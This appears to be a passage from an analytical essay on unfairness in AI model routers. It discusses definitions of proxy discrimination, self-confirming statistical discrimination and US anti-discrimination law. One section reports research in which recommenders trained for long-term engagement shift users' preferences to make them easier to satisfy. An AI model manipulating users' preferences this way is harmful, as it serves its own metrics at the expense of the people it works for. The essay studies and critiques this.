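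Hellman's other case is unintentional redlining. A bank's algorithm has no data on race but predicts loan repayment from zip codes, and so disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. Hellman concludes that Prince and Schwarcz's account wrongly clears the bank.

This objection assumes that a proxy must be useful *only* because of its link to the group. Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so zip codes would count if controlling for race removed some of their predictive power. That answers the objection but makes the account much broader, because many cues get a little of their predictive power from group differences.

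### History and intention

Another approach considers why a trait correlates with a protected characteristic. Under an earlier proposal in *Defining Disparate Treatment* (Hellman, 2023), which Hellman also criticized, a trait is a proxy if the correlation results from past discrimination or injustice. Housing discrimination helps explain why zip codes correlate with race in the United States, so the redlining bank is using a proxy by this definition.

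According to Hellman, Johnson asks in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) whether the trait picks out the people it does because of a chain of events that began with discrimination against the group. This version doesn't require a current correlation. It explains the redlining case well but probably fails on the support group, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

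US constitutional law looks at the decision-maker's intent instead. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. About 98% of veterans were men, but the Court held that this wasn't sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, rather than merely in spite of it. Under this account, neither the insurer nor the bank is using a proxy, because nobody chose the cue to reach the group.

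A router that learns its own cues would almost never use proxies in this sense, even if its routing closely tracked race. The account also gives developers a reason not to examine which cues their router uses. Tschantz cites a similar concern that, in hiring, a test based on what employers know about their models would discourage them from examining those models closely.

### Hellman's answer

Hellman now thinks that all three accounts describe ways people use the word "proxy", and that no fact about the word can settle which is correct. The more useful question is when we should treat a decision based on the cue as if it were based on the protected characteristic. Hellman argues that the answer depends on what discrimination is and why the characteristic is protected.

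An employer who sincerely rejects race as a criterion may still unconsciously rate a Black applicant lower because of race. If discrimination means acting for a racial reason, this employer doesn't discriminate by race, and only the intentional account of proxies makes sense. If discrimination means that race caused the worse treatment, the employer does discriminate, and the statistical and historical accounts are also possible.

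Hellman takes the causal view and holds that race and sex are protected because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, a cue is a proxy if the protected characteristic helps to cause the decision through the cue and using the cue expresses something similar to using the characteristic itself. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so Wellesley is a proxy for sex. Zip codes are a less clear case, but the well-known history of redlining gives them some of the same meaning as race. A university's preference for students whose parents didn't attend college isn't a proxy for race, even if the university adopts it to increase racial diversity.

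This explains why people disagree, but it doesn't give developers a simple rule. It is also harder to apply to a router, because users rarely know which cue the router used and so may not see any message in its choice.

### Three cues compared

Suppose a router uses three cues to choose between the brief and guided models, and no one picked any of them to target a protected group. One user writes "finna", which is African American English for "about to". Another asks when to take tablets during the Ramadan fast. A third asks what "amortization" means. The table shows whether each cue is likely to count as a proxy.

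| Account | "Finna", for race | Ramadan question, for religion | Definition, for national origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation alone | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Probably | Probably | No |
| Historical | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Intentional | No | No | No |
| Hellman's own view | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The Ramadan question has no obvious bearing on how someone wants a mortgage explained. If it helps the router anyway, the most likely reason is that Muslim users in the training data preferred one model, which would make the question a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's account. "Finna" is less clear, because it might also indicate that a user of any race likes informal language. It would still be a proxy if it helped the router partly because preferences differ by race.

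These two cues differ under the historical account. Slavery and segregation help explain why African American English is associated with race, but discrimination doesn't explain why Muslims fast. Discrimination usually doesn't explain a request for a definition either, as with the accountant who trained in another language. But it could if the user never learned financial terms because their group had worse schools.

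In the earlier example, 44% of non-native speakers and 32% of native speakers asked for a definition, so the cue is weakly correlated with national origin. But both groups wanted the guided model equally often, so the cue's usefulness can't come from a difference between them, and it isn't a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's account. A router that relied on this cue still misrouted non-native experts twice as often as native ones. Such a burden on a group can matter legally even when the cue isn't a proxy.

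### When the preference belongs to the culture

The hardest case is when the developer has a good reason to predict a preference that is tied to a protected characteristic. For example, many observant Muslims avoid paying interest. Suppose the developer adds a version of the assistant that explains interest-free home finance, and the router uses questions about Ramadan to decide who gets it.

Suppose also that 1,000 of 10,000 users are Muslim, and that half of them want this version, compared with 1% of other users. Among Muslims, 30% of those who want it ask about Ramadan, and so do 20% of those who don't. Among everyone else, 1% ask. The cue then raises the probability that a user wants the version from 6% to 44% overall, but only from 50% to 60% among Muslims.

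Most of the cue's usefulness therefore comes from religion, but some remains after controlling for religion, perhaps because people who ask about Ramadan are more observant. This makes the cue a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part" standard, but not under the stricter reading that Hellman criticizes. It is not a proxy under the historical account, and it is one under the intentional account only if the developer chose Ramadan questions to find Muslims.

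Controlling for religion seems less appropriate here than in the insurance case. The insurer's customers don't want to pay more because of their genes, while some Muslim users want an answer that fits their religion. If the developer removed everything in the cue that reflected religion, the router would lose most of its ability to identify these users.

The cue may not even be separable from the characteristic. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes this argument about race, using the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India. In 1920, a district court ruled that Thind could become a US citizen, at a time when the law restricted naturalization to white people and people of African descent. The appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether someone of Thind's caste, ancestry and birthplace was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he wasn't. Judges had used these traits to decide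 a person's race, so it makes little sense to treat race as something separate that a programmer can subtract from them. Similarly, fasting during Ramadan is part of being an observant Muslim, as well as evidence of it.

Hellman's approach avoids having to decide whether a cue is a proxy for a protected characteristic or part of it. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, we should treat this as discrimination by disability either way. By the same reasoning, a developer who routes users by whether they ask about Ramadan should be able to justify routing them by religion.

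Justifying this routing might be possible, because Hellman doesn't think using a proxy is always wrong. A version that adds interest-free options to the usual advice would be easier to justify than one that leaves out ordinary mortgages. In this example, 189 of the 340 users who ask about Ramadan don't want the special version, and 100 of those 189 are Muslim.

### Testing a router

Tschantz breaks the rival definitions into seven elements and argues that the case for calling something proxy discrimination gets stronger as more of them hold. The table adapts the elements to a router.

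| Element | What it means | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | The cue predicts the protected characteristic | Try to guess the characteristic from the cue |
| Use | The cue affects the choice of model | Change only the cue |
| Target unused | The router doesn't use the characteristic itself | Change only the group label |
| Bottom-line impact | Groups get the models at different rates | Compare the rates |
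| Consequential use | Using the cue causes that difference | Hide the cue and compare the rates again |
| Capacity-induced use | The router uses the cue because it predicts the characteristic | Retrain on data in which it doesn't |
| Substitution | The router uses the cue because it can't use the characteristic | Retrain with the characteristic included and see whether the cue matters less |

If correlation is enough to make a cue a proxy, an auditor needs only the capacity test. Even that test has no single answer for a given cue, because correlations vary from place to place and depend on the other cues available. The spelling "colour" may reveal little about whether a user is an immigrant unless the router also has data showing that they live in the United States.

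Prince and Schwarcz's account requires the last two tests in the table. For these, the auditor needs to know users' protected characteristics and which answers they prefer, which is one reason Prince and Schwarcz suggest allowing or even requiring firms to collect data on protected characteristics. The substitution test can also mislead when a cue and a characteristic overlap closely. Tschantz notes that ridge regression, a common method, may split the weight evenly between two equally useful inputs, so each can look like a proxy for the other.

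In a neural router, the proxy may be a combination of cues that each look harmless. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) shows how to search inside a model for parts that strongly predict a protected characteristic and influence the result. People then have to judge which of these proxies are inappropriate to use.

On Hellman's view, changing only the cue is a useful first step because it shows whether the cue affects the choice of model. For example, an auditor could replace "finna" with "about to" and leave the rest of the message alone. But the auditor would also need evidence that race helps explain who uses the word, and would need to judge what choosing a model based on it expresses. Surveys of how people interpret the cue might help with that judgment.

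No test of the router's choices can show whether a cue is a proxy under the other two accounts. Under the intentional account, an auditor would need design documents or testimony about why the developer chose the cue. Under the historical account, the auditor would need evidence of how the cue became linked to the protected characteristic, and on Johnson's version, a search for current correlations could miss some proxies.

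The earlier test, which compares outcomes among people who want the same thing, doesn't require defining a proxy. It also detects the harm to non-native experts that most of the proxy accounts miss. But as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out, someone would still have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

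## Can a wrong guess confirm itself?

A developer who tests a router for unfairness relies on data that the router helped to produce, so a wrong guess about a group can persist. The router may never try the model that would reveal the mistake, users may adapt their behavior to the answers they get, or the answers may gradually change what users want.

### When the system never tries the other model

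As before, suppose half of guided types and 20% of brief types ask for a definition in their first message. If p is the router's estimate of the share of guided types in a user's group, someone who asks is more likely than not to be a guided type when

0.5 × p > 0.2 × (1 − p)

This is true only if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, a router that picks the more likely type after one message gives everyone in the group the brief model, including people who ask for definitions.

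Suppose the router estimates that 20% of a group wants the guided model, but half does. The router then misroutes half of the group. A correct estimate would reduce that to 35%. If the system learns what a group wants only from reactions to the guided model, it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

Bad luck alone can start a self-confirming wrong guess. If the developer first tries the guided model on ten members of the group, there is about a 5% chance that two or fewer will like it, which would put the estimated share below 2/7. With 40 trials, the chance of an estimate that low falls to about 0.3%. Small groups are more at risk because the developer has fewer members to learn from.

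Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, call this problem *perpetual underestimation*. They study it as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker learns an option's value only by trying it. In their model, a series of firms each hire one worker from a pool of candidates. The firms have no prejudice and share data about past hires, but they learn a worker's skill only after hiring. They estimate separately for each group how well visible characteristics predict skill, although the two groups are identical.

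A few disappointing hires can make the minority group look worse than it is. If each firm sees one candidate from each group, this error corrects itself, because the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate. But if there are many majority candidates, at least one of them usually looks good. Firms may then never hire from the minority again, so they learn nothing more about it. For a simple version with one characteristic, Komiyama and Noda prove that even a modest imbalance creates a lasting risk that firms will stop hiring from the minority. Over 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates for each minority candidate are enough to create that risk.

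Users don't compete with each other for a model, so a large majority doesn't crowd out a minority in quite this way. But varied evidence helps in both cases. Even with the mistaken estimate of 20%, a second request for a definition is still enough for the router to try the guided model, so the loop is strongest in short conversations, which most are.

The router might also detect that too many people ask for definitions. If only 20% of the group were guided types, 26% of its members should ask, but 35% do. However, counting cues can't show whether the 20% estimate is wrong, because 35% would also ask if the estimate were right and 31% of the group's brief types asked, as might happen with non-native experts like the accountant.

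Unequal attention can also make the data about one group less reliable. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) models an online market where sellers have good or bad ratings. Sellers' quality changes over time, and only a sale can correct a wrong rating. If buyers favor well-rated sellers from one group, those sellers make more sales, so the bad ones among them lose their good ratings sooner. A good rating is then more reliable in that group, which justifies the buyers' choice.

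Ratings can be much less reliable for sellers who make fewer sales. Suppose a seller's quality changes every ten months on average, and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. By Che and colleagues' formula, a good rating is right 92% of the time for sellers with two sales a month, but only 67% of the time for sellers with one sale every five months. A stored label such as "wants guided answers" could have the same problem. If the router acts on the label mainly for one group, users in that group have more chances to show that it is out of date. Old labels in the other group stay uncorrected, so it remains reasonable for the router to ignore them.

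### Complaints, trials and their costs

Complaints can reveal the mistake without an experiment. Suppose 10% of guided types complain when they get a brief answer. If the router's estimate is 200 guided types in a group of 1,000 but there are 500, brief answers will draw 50 complaints instead of the predicted 20. This works only if the group's members complain as readily as other people do. If only 4% of its guided types complain, there will be 20 complaints, as predicted.

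Random trials can test the estimate without depending on who speaks up. Suppose the developer gives the guided model to 50 of the 1,000 users at random. If the estimate of 20% is right, about 10 of them will like it. The other 40 will have the wrong model, compared with about 10 if there had been no trial. If half the group wants the guided model, about 25 will like it. On average, the trial then gives no additional people the wrong model, because either model would suit half of these users.

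Trying the guided model only on users who ask for a definition misroutes fewer people. Of 50 such users, about 19 want the guided model if the estimate is right, and about 36 want it if half the group does. These trials are about as informative as the earlier ones, but they misroute only about 12 additional people if the estimate is right. These figures optimistically assume that reactions always reveal a user's type.

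Komiyama and Noda's main remedy also directs trials to where they are most useful. Their rule judges each candidate by the upper confidence bound, which is the highest skill that the data can plausibly support. A government subsidy covers the difference between this figure and the firm's best estimate. For the router, an estimate of 20% based on ten users has a 95% range that extends to about 50%, well above 2/7, so the router would try the guided model on people who ask for definitions. With the same estimate from 1,000 users, the range ends below 23%, so the router would stop the trials.

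In Komiyama and Noda's model, the total subsidy grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. A hybrid version ends the subsidy once firms have enough data about the minority, so the total barely grows with the number of hires.

They also consider the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. Their version requires every firm to interview at least one candidate from each group. This corrects underestimation if interviews are informative, but it can shut out a better candidate from the majority. In simulations, ending the rule after 100 rounds reduced the losses. A router could similarly show some users both answers for a while. Two answers cost more to generate and take longer to read, but the user sees the one they prefer.

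The firms in the model need a subsidy because each hires only once and gains nothing from what later firms learn. A developer keeps the benefit of its experiments, so it has more reason to run them. But users in the trials get some worse answers for the benefit of later users, and this burden falls on a larger share of a small group. Fifty trials would involve a quarter of a group of 200, but only 0.5% of a group of 10,000.

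### When people adapt

The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model hold a false belief, whereas in Kenneth Arrow's 1973 theory such a belief becomes true. Che and colleagues explain that Phelps started from existing group differences, while Arrow showed how unequal treatment could create them.

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed this idea in a model of job assignments. This simplified example uses the same mechanism. Half of qualified applicants clearly pass a test, and the other half get an unclear result. Among unqualified applicants, 80% clearly fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer loses four times as much on a bad hire as it gains from a good one, so employers hire only people with at least an 80% chance of being qualified. Before applying, people decide whether to train. In both groups, people's training costs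 are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the job.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share employers expect to be qualified | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is qualified | 91% | 71% |
| Do employers hire on an unclear result? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a job with training | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of a job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Gain from training | 80 points | 50 points |
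| Share who find training worthwhile | 80% | 50% |

The last row matches the first, so employers are right about both groups, even though the groups started out identical. An auditor checking employers' beliefs for accuracy would find no mistake. A single employer couldn't fix the problem, because hiring group 2 applicants with unclear results would lose money until many more people in group 2 had trained.

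Users of an assistant may adapt too. Someone who asks for a definition, gets one terse line and then receives another dense answer may stop asking. Suppose two groups each have 35% guided types, and 20% of the brief types in both ask for definitions. In one group, the router responds to these requests by switching to the guided model, and half of the guided types keep asking. In the other, it ignores the requests, and only 30% of the guided types keep asking. A user who asks is now a guided type 57% of the time in the first group and 45% of the time in the second. The router's different treatment of the groups now fits how their users behave, even though both groups have the same mix of preferences.

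Some users may leave instead. In the earlier group, half of the users wanted guided answers and everyone got brief ones. If three-quarters of the guided types leave, guided types make up 20% of the remaining users, and the mistaken estimate becomes correct.

Adaptation can also hide the harm to users who stay. The accountant who gets step-by-step explanations after every question about an English term may start looking terms up elsewhere. Requests for definitions then become a more reliable sign that a user wants such explanations, which improves the router's measured accuracy even though the assistant is now less useful to the accountant.

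### Evidence from French supermarkets

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) tested whether managers' bias affects how well people work. It studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain, over 4,371 working days. A computer assigned the cashiers' shifts without considering their preferences, so the managers they worked under varied almost at random. The managers took an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked North African names with words for bad employees.

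The table shows how outcomes changed for cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names when their manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher. Each change is relative to the change for other cashiers under the same managers.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days absent | 1.6% | +1 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | About 0 | −3.3 |
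| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

Glover and colleagues think that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. In a later survey, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, who had also assigned them less cleaning. Hostility doesn't seem to have been the cause, because the cashiers didn't report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. Only half of the cashiers contacted for the survey responded, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

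The bias measure was noisy, since people's scores on such tests vary between sittings, but this would tend to make the estimated effects too small. A more important limit is that the study compared the same cashiers on different days. This can show that a manager's bias lowers performance, but not whether expecting discrimination makes people train less, as it does in Coate and Loury's model.

The problem also didn't show up in the averages. Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally overall, but under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers. Similarly, a developer who finds two groups equally satisfied could miss that one would be happier with better routing.

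### Changing behavior that has already adapted

Random trials don't solve the problem once users have adapted, because the trials would confirm that the router's estimates are accurate. The developer has to respond to requests for definitions even where the current data doesn't justify it, and keep doing so until users notice.

In the group where guided types had stopped asking, the router gives everyone the brief model and misroutes 350 of 1,000 users. If it starts giving the guided model to people who ask, it misroutes 375 at first, because most of those people are brief types. If guided types then start asking as often as they do in the other group, the number falls to 305. The extra early errors are worthwhile only if enough users change their behavior.

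Laboratory experiments on hiring give some reason for optimism. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) tested subsidies of different sizes and durations for hiring workers from a disadvantaged group. All had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated discrimination. But according to Komiyama and Noda, a later version of this work shows that the benefits are short-lived if the policy ends before people's beliefs have changed.

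Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action can backfire by leaving employers correctly believing that one group is less productive, even if the groups began as equals. If employers fill a quota with group members who failed the test, training does less to improve the group's chances, so fewer members may train. Similarly, if a router gave everyone in a group the guided model, they would have no reason to ask for it. This outcome may be less likely than the theory suggests. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome in experiments but not the bad one, because participants invested more than predicted.

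*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to algorithms that consider many features at once. In the extended model, using a separate rule for each group works well if the rules can identify qualified people perfectly. Otherwise, a group that starts with few qualified members can stay that way, because the most profitable rule for that group may discourage training more than a shared rule would. Hiding group membership isn't a reliable fix either. In the related hiring model of *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023), it can help both sides, hurt both, or help one at the other's expense.

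In Liu and colleagues' model, subsidizing training improves the disadvantaged group's qualification rate even when the algorithm is imperfect. The closest equivalent for a router is probably to make asking easier for users, for example with an "explain this" button under each answer.

### When answers change what people want

Users might also come to prefer the answers they get. A novice who receives only brief answers for a year may learn the terms, or get used to not having things explained. A test based on the user's current preferences would then find no misrouting.

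Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated this kind of change in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using a recommender, a program that chooses items for a feed. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Some preferences made users more predictable, so the recommender could gain engagement by pushing users toward those preferences.

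The table compares recommenders trained for immediate engagement, for long-term engagement, and for long-term engagement with a penalty for shifting preferences. For each, it shows how well the items users chose matched their current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
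| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender performed best when judged by users' current preferences and worst by the other two standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation, so the results don't show how common it is. But training a router for long-term satisfaction could create a similar incentive if brief types were easier to please.

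Some changes in preference are harmless, as when people learn more about mortgages, but it is hard to know how someone's tastes would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough baseline. A developer could do the same by continuing to assign models at random to a small group of users, though those users would often get the wrong model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with such a baseline.

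A system can also slow down changes that would have happened without it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adjust to their circumstances while a personal assistant pulls them toward its stored picture of them. At each step, the picture moves a fraction λ of the way toward the person's current values, and the person moves a fraction α of the way toward the picture. If we ignore social influence and random variation, their equations imply that

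lag with the assistant = lag without it × (1 + α/λ)

where the lag is how far a person's values trail behind steadily changing circumstances. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the lag triples. A router that rarely revises its guess about a user has a low λ, so it could hold back a novice who is becoming an expert. In the model, people keep using an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of step with their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", but they demonstrate it with equations and simulations, not data from real users.

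No published experiment appears to have tested whether a preference router changes its users' preferences or the cues they give. The closest study is probably *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), in which 266 people considered controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement, and others debated either a standard chatbot or one that had personal information about them. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially toward theirs. Personalization increased both shifts.

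That is weak evidence about routing, because a single debate may not change a firm opinion even if months of brief answers can change how much explanation someone wants. Tomašev and colleagues cite stronger effects elsewhere, including brief AI dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. But those dialogues were attempts to persuade, which a router's answers usually aren't.

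To test this directly, the developer could randomly assign new users to the brief or guided model for several months, then offer everyone both. If people who had used the brief model chose it more often than people who had used the guided one, using it had probably changed what they wanted. The developer would also need to contact people who had stopped using the assistant, because those given the wrong model would be the most likely to leave.

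## What does US discrimination law say?

US law prohibits certain businesses, such as employers and lenders, from treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. In some fields, it also restricts neutral practices that burden one group more than another. It doesn't prohibit guessing what people want, so whether a router is lawful depends on how it sorts users, who deploys it and for what purpose.

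### When the generalization is true

Treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic is *disparate treatment*, even if an employer is right about the group's average. Being right may show that the employer isn't prejudiced, but it is usually not a legal defense.

The leading case is *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women equal monthly pensions, but it made women contribute almost 15% more from their wages because women live longer on average and so typically collect more in total. Although the statistics were correct, the Supreme Court ruled against the department under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, because Title VII protects individuals, not groups. Many women die younger than the average man, and those women had paid extra for years of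 pension they would never receive.

The department argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidize women. The Court replied that group insurance always involves subsidies, since fit people pay for unfit ones, and that only habit made men subsidizing women seem less fair.

Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant that explains their benefits, and that group A in the earlier example is men and group B is women. Only 20% of the men want the guided model, compared with 60% of the women. A router that uses sex is slightly more accurate overall, but it gives every man the brief model. The test in *Manhart* was whether a person would have been treated differently but for their sex. A man who asks for a definition gets the brief model, while a woman who sends the same message gets the guided one, so the gain in accuracy would probably not make the router lawful.

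In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a job transfer must show some harm to the terms or conditions of employment, but the harm doesn't have to be significant. The employer could still argue that a badly matched explanation is too trivial to count. That argument would probably succeed if the answer was merely too terse, but it might fail if the answer omitted an enrollment deadline.

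Replacing the sex label with a proxy doesn't protect a developer who chose the proxy for that purpose. Even officials who want to narrow discrimination law accept this. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, treats a deliberately chosen proxy as intentional discrimination. It cites a court's examples of gray hair as a proxy for age and wheelchairs as a proxy for disability. *Feeney* implies that a cue the router learned by itself is harder to challenge as intentional discrimination.

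### Neutral practices with unequal effects

*Disparate impact* covers neutral practices that burden a protected group more than others and lack sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court first recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it thought Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives behind them.

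*Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) made such cases harder to win. Most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were nonwhite, while most of its other workers were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough by itself and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. They also had to persuade the court that the company's business reasons weren't good enough. Congress reversed this last requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out.

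1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court extended disparate impact to housing by five votes to four. It reasoned that the Fair Housing Act's wording covers the results of an action as well as the mindset behind it, since the Act forbids refusing to rent or sell a home or "otherwise" making one unavailable because of a protected characteristic. But the Court warned that a statistical gap alone must not create liability, because businesses might then adopt racial quotas to protect themselves.

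### Applying the steps to a router

A common test for the first step is the *four-fifths guideline*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An auditor divides the less successful group's selection rate by the more successful group's, and agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is for employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, so applying it to a chatbot only illustrates the calculation.

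Suppose we treat the brief model as the job that everyone wants. The router that ignores groups gives it to 74% of group A and 62% of group B, a ratio of 0.84, which would pass. The router that uses groups gives it to all of group A and 62% of group B, a ratio of 0.62, which would fail. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes and adds a perfect router that gives every user the model they want.

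| Outcome treated as favorable | Ignoring groups | Using groups | Perfect router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting the brief model | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Getting the guided model | 0.68 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Getting the model the user wants | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Learning about the early repayment charge | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In hiring, it is obvious which outcome people want. In routing, whether the router that ignores groups passes depends on which model we call favorable, and the perfect router does worst by the brief-model measure. The third row makes more sense if the models differ only in style, but the fourth row also matters if one model leaves out something everyone needs to know.

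A ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee safety, because under the guidelines smaller gaps can also count as adverse impact if they are significant both statistically and in practice. With 500 users per group, the gap between 74% and 62% would arise by chance less than once in 10,000. A chatbot with millions of users would produce statistically significant gaps all the time, so most of the argument would be about whether they matter in practice.

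Someone challenging the router would next have to show that a specific practice, sending people who ask for a definition to the guided model, caused the gap between the groups. The developer could reply that the router treats this request identically in both groups, and that the gap exists because the groups want different things. Duke Power hadn't created the segregated schools that left fewer Black workers with diplomas either, but its diploma requirement turned unequal schooling into unequal access to jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel would require proof that the practice, rather than external factors, caused the gap, which would strengthen the developer's defense.

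At the second step, the developer has decent evidence, because routing by the cue misroutes fewer users than giving everyone the brief model. But this evidence justifies only the differences that users want. It doesn't justify the brief model mentioning an early repayment charge less often.

The third step depends on how the court weighs mistakes. If every mistake is equally bad, giving everyone the same model removes the gap but serves users worse, so it isn't an equally effective alternative. If misrouting a novice is three times as bad as misrouting an expert, as in the earlier example, giving everyone the guided model removes the gap and lowers the total loss. The developer could still object that guided answers cost more to generate, and under *Wards Cove*, cost is relevant to whether an alternative is equally effective.

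A developer who finds a gap can't simply give each group its own threshold, because that is disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, but the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

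Changing the routing rule for everyone is safer than adding a language label. The router that pooled native and non-native English speakers misrouted non-native experts twice as often as native ones. A label would help the accountant, but people who sent the same message would then get different models because of their background. The router could instead check every user's messages for other evidence of expertise, such as correct use of financial terms.

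### Which laws reach a chatbot?

No federal law applies this three-step test to every business. Most discrimination statutes cover one field, and several cover only intentional discrimination.

| Law | Who has to comply | Disparate impact? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII | Employers, employment agencies, unions, training programs | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | Disputed |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers, mortgage lenders and others | Yes |
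| Title II of the Civil Rights Act | Hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places | Unsettled |
| Section 1981 | Anyone making or performing a contract | No |
| California's Unruh Act | Businesses in California | Generally no, except for some disability claims |

Title VII covers employment, so it doesn't apply when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about amortization. It could apply if an employer used the router to interview candidates, or to explain benefits to its staff as in the earlier example. The company that supplied the software might then also be liable.

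*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that supplies screening software to employers can itself be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and says that all of them rejected him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings don't establish that Workday discriminated. Under the agency theory, a developer whose router merely changes how an employer's assistant explains things would be harder to sue than one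 whose router helps decide whom to interview.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction, but mainly regulates creditors. A bank that offers its own assistant is a creditor, but a general-purpose chatbot that explains mortgages usually isn't. Customers would often talk to a bank's assistant before applying for anything, so the rules on discouraging people from applying matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed those rules in 2026, according to Mondaq.

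The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Some lower courts have accepted or assumed that it does, relying on legislative history. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that it doesn't because, unlike the Fair Housing Act, it has no phrase about results. In 2018, the same office advised the CFPB that it could be reasonable to read the act as covering disparate impact. At the time, courts had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024.

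The Fair Housing Act could apply to a landlord's AI assistant that described vacant apartments less fully to some groups, or to a mortgage lender's assistant that left out some available loans. It would be a stretch to apply it to a chatbot that only explains how mortgages work.

Title II of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on public accommodations, is a poor fit because it lists physical places and doesn't cover sex discrimination. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber complained about harassment in AOL's chat rooms, and a federal court held that the chat rooms weren't a place of public accommodation. A chatbot company would probably argue the same about its service.

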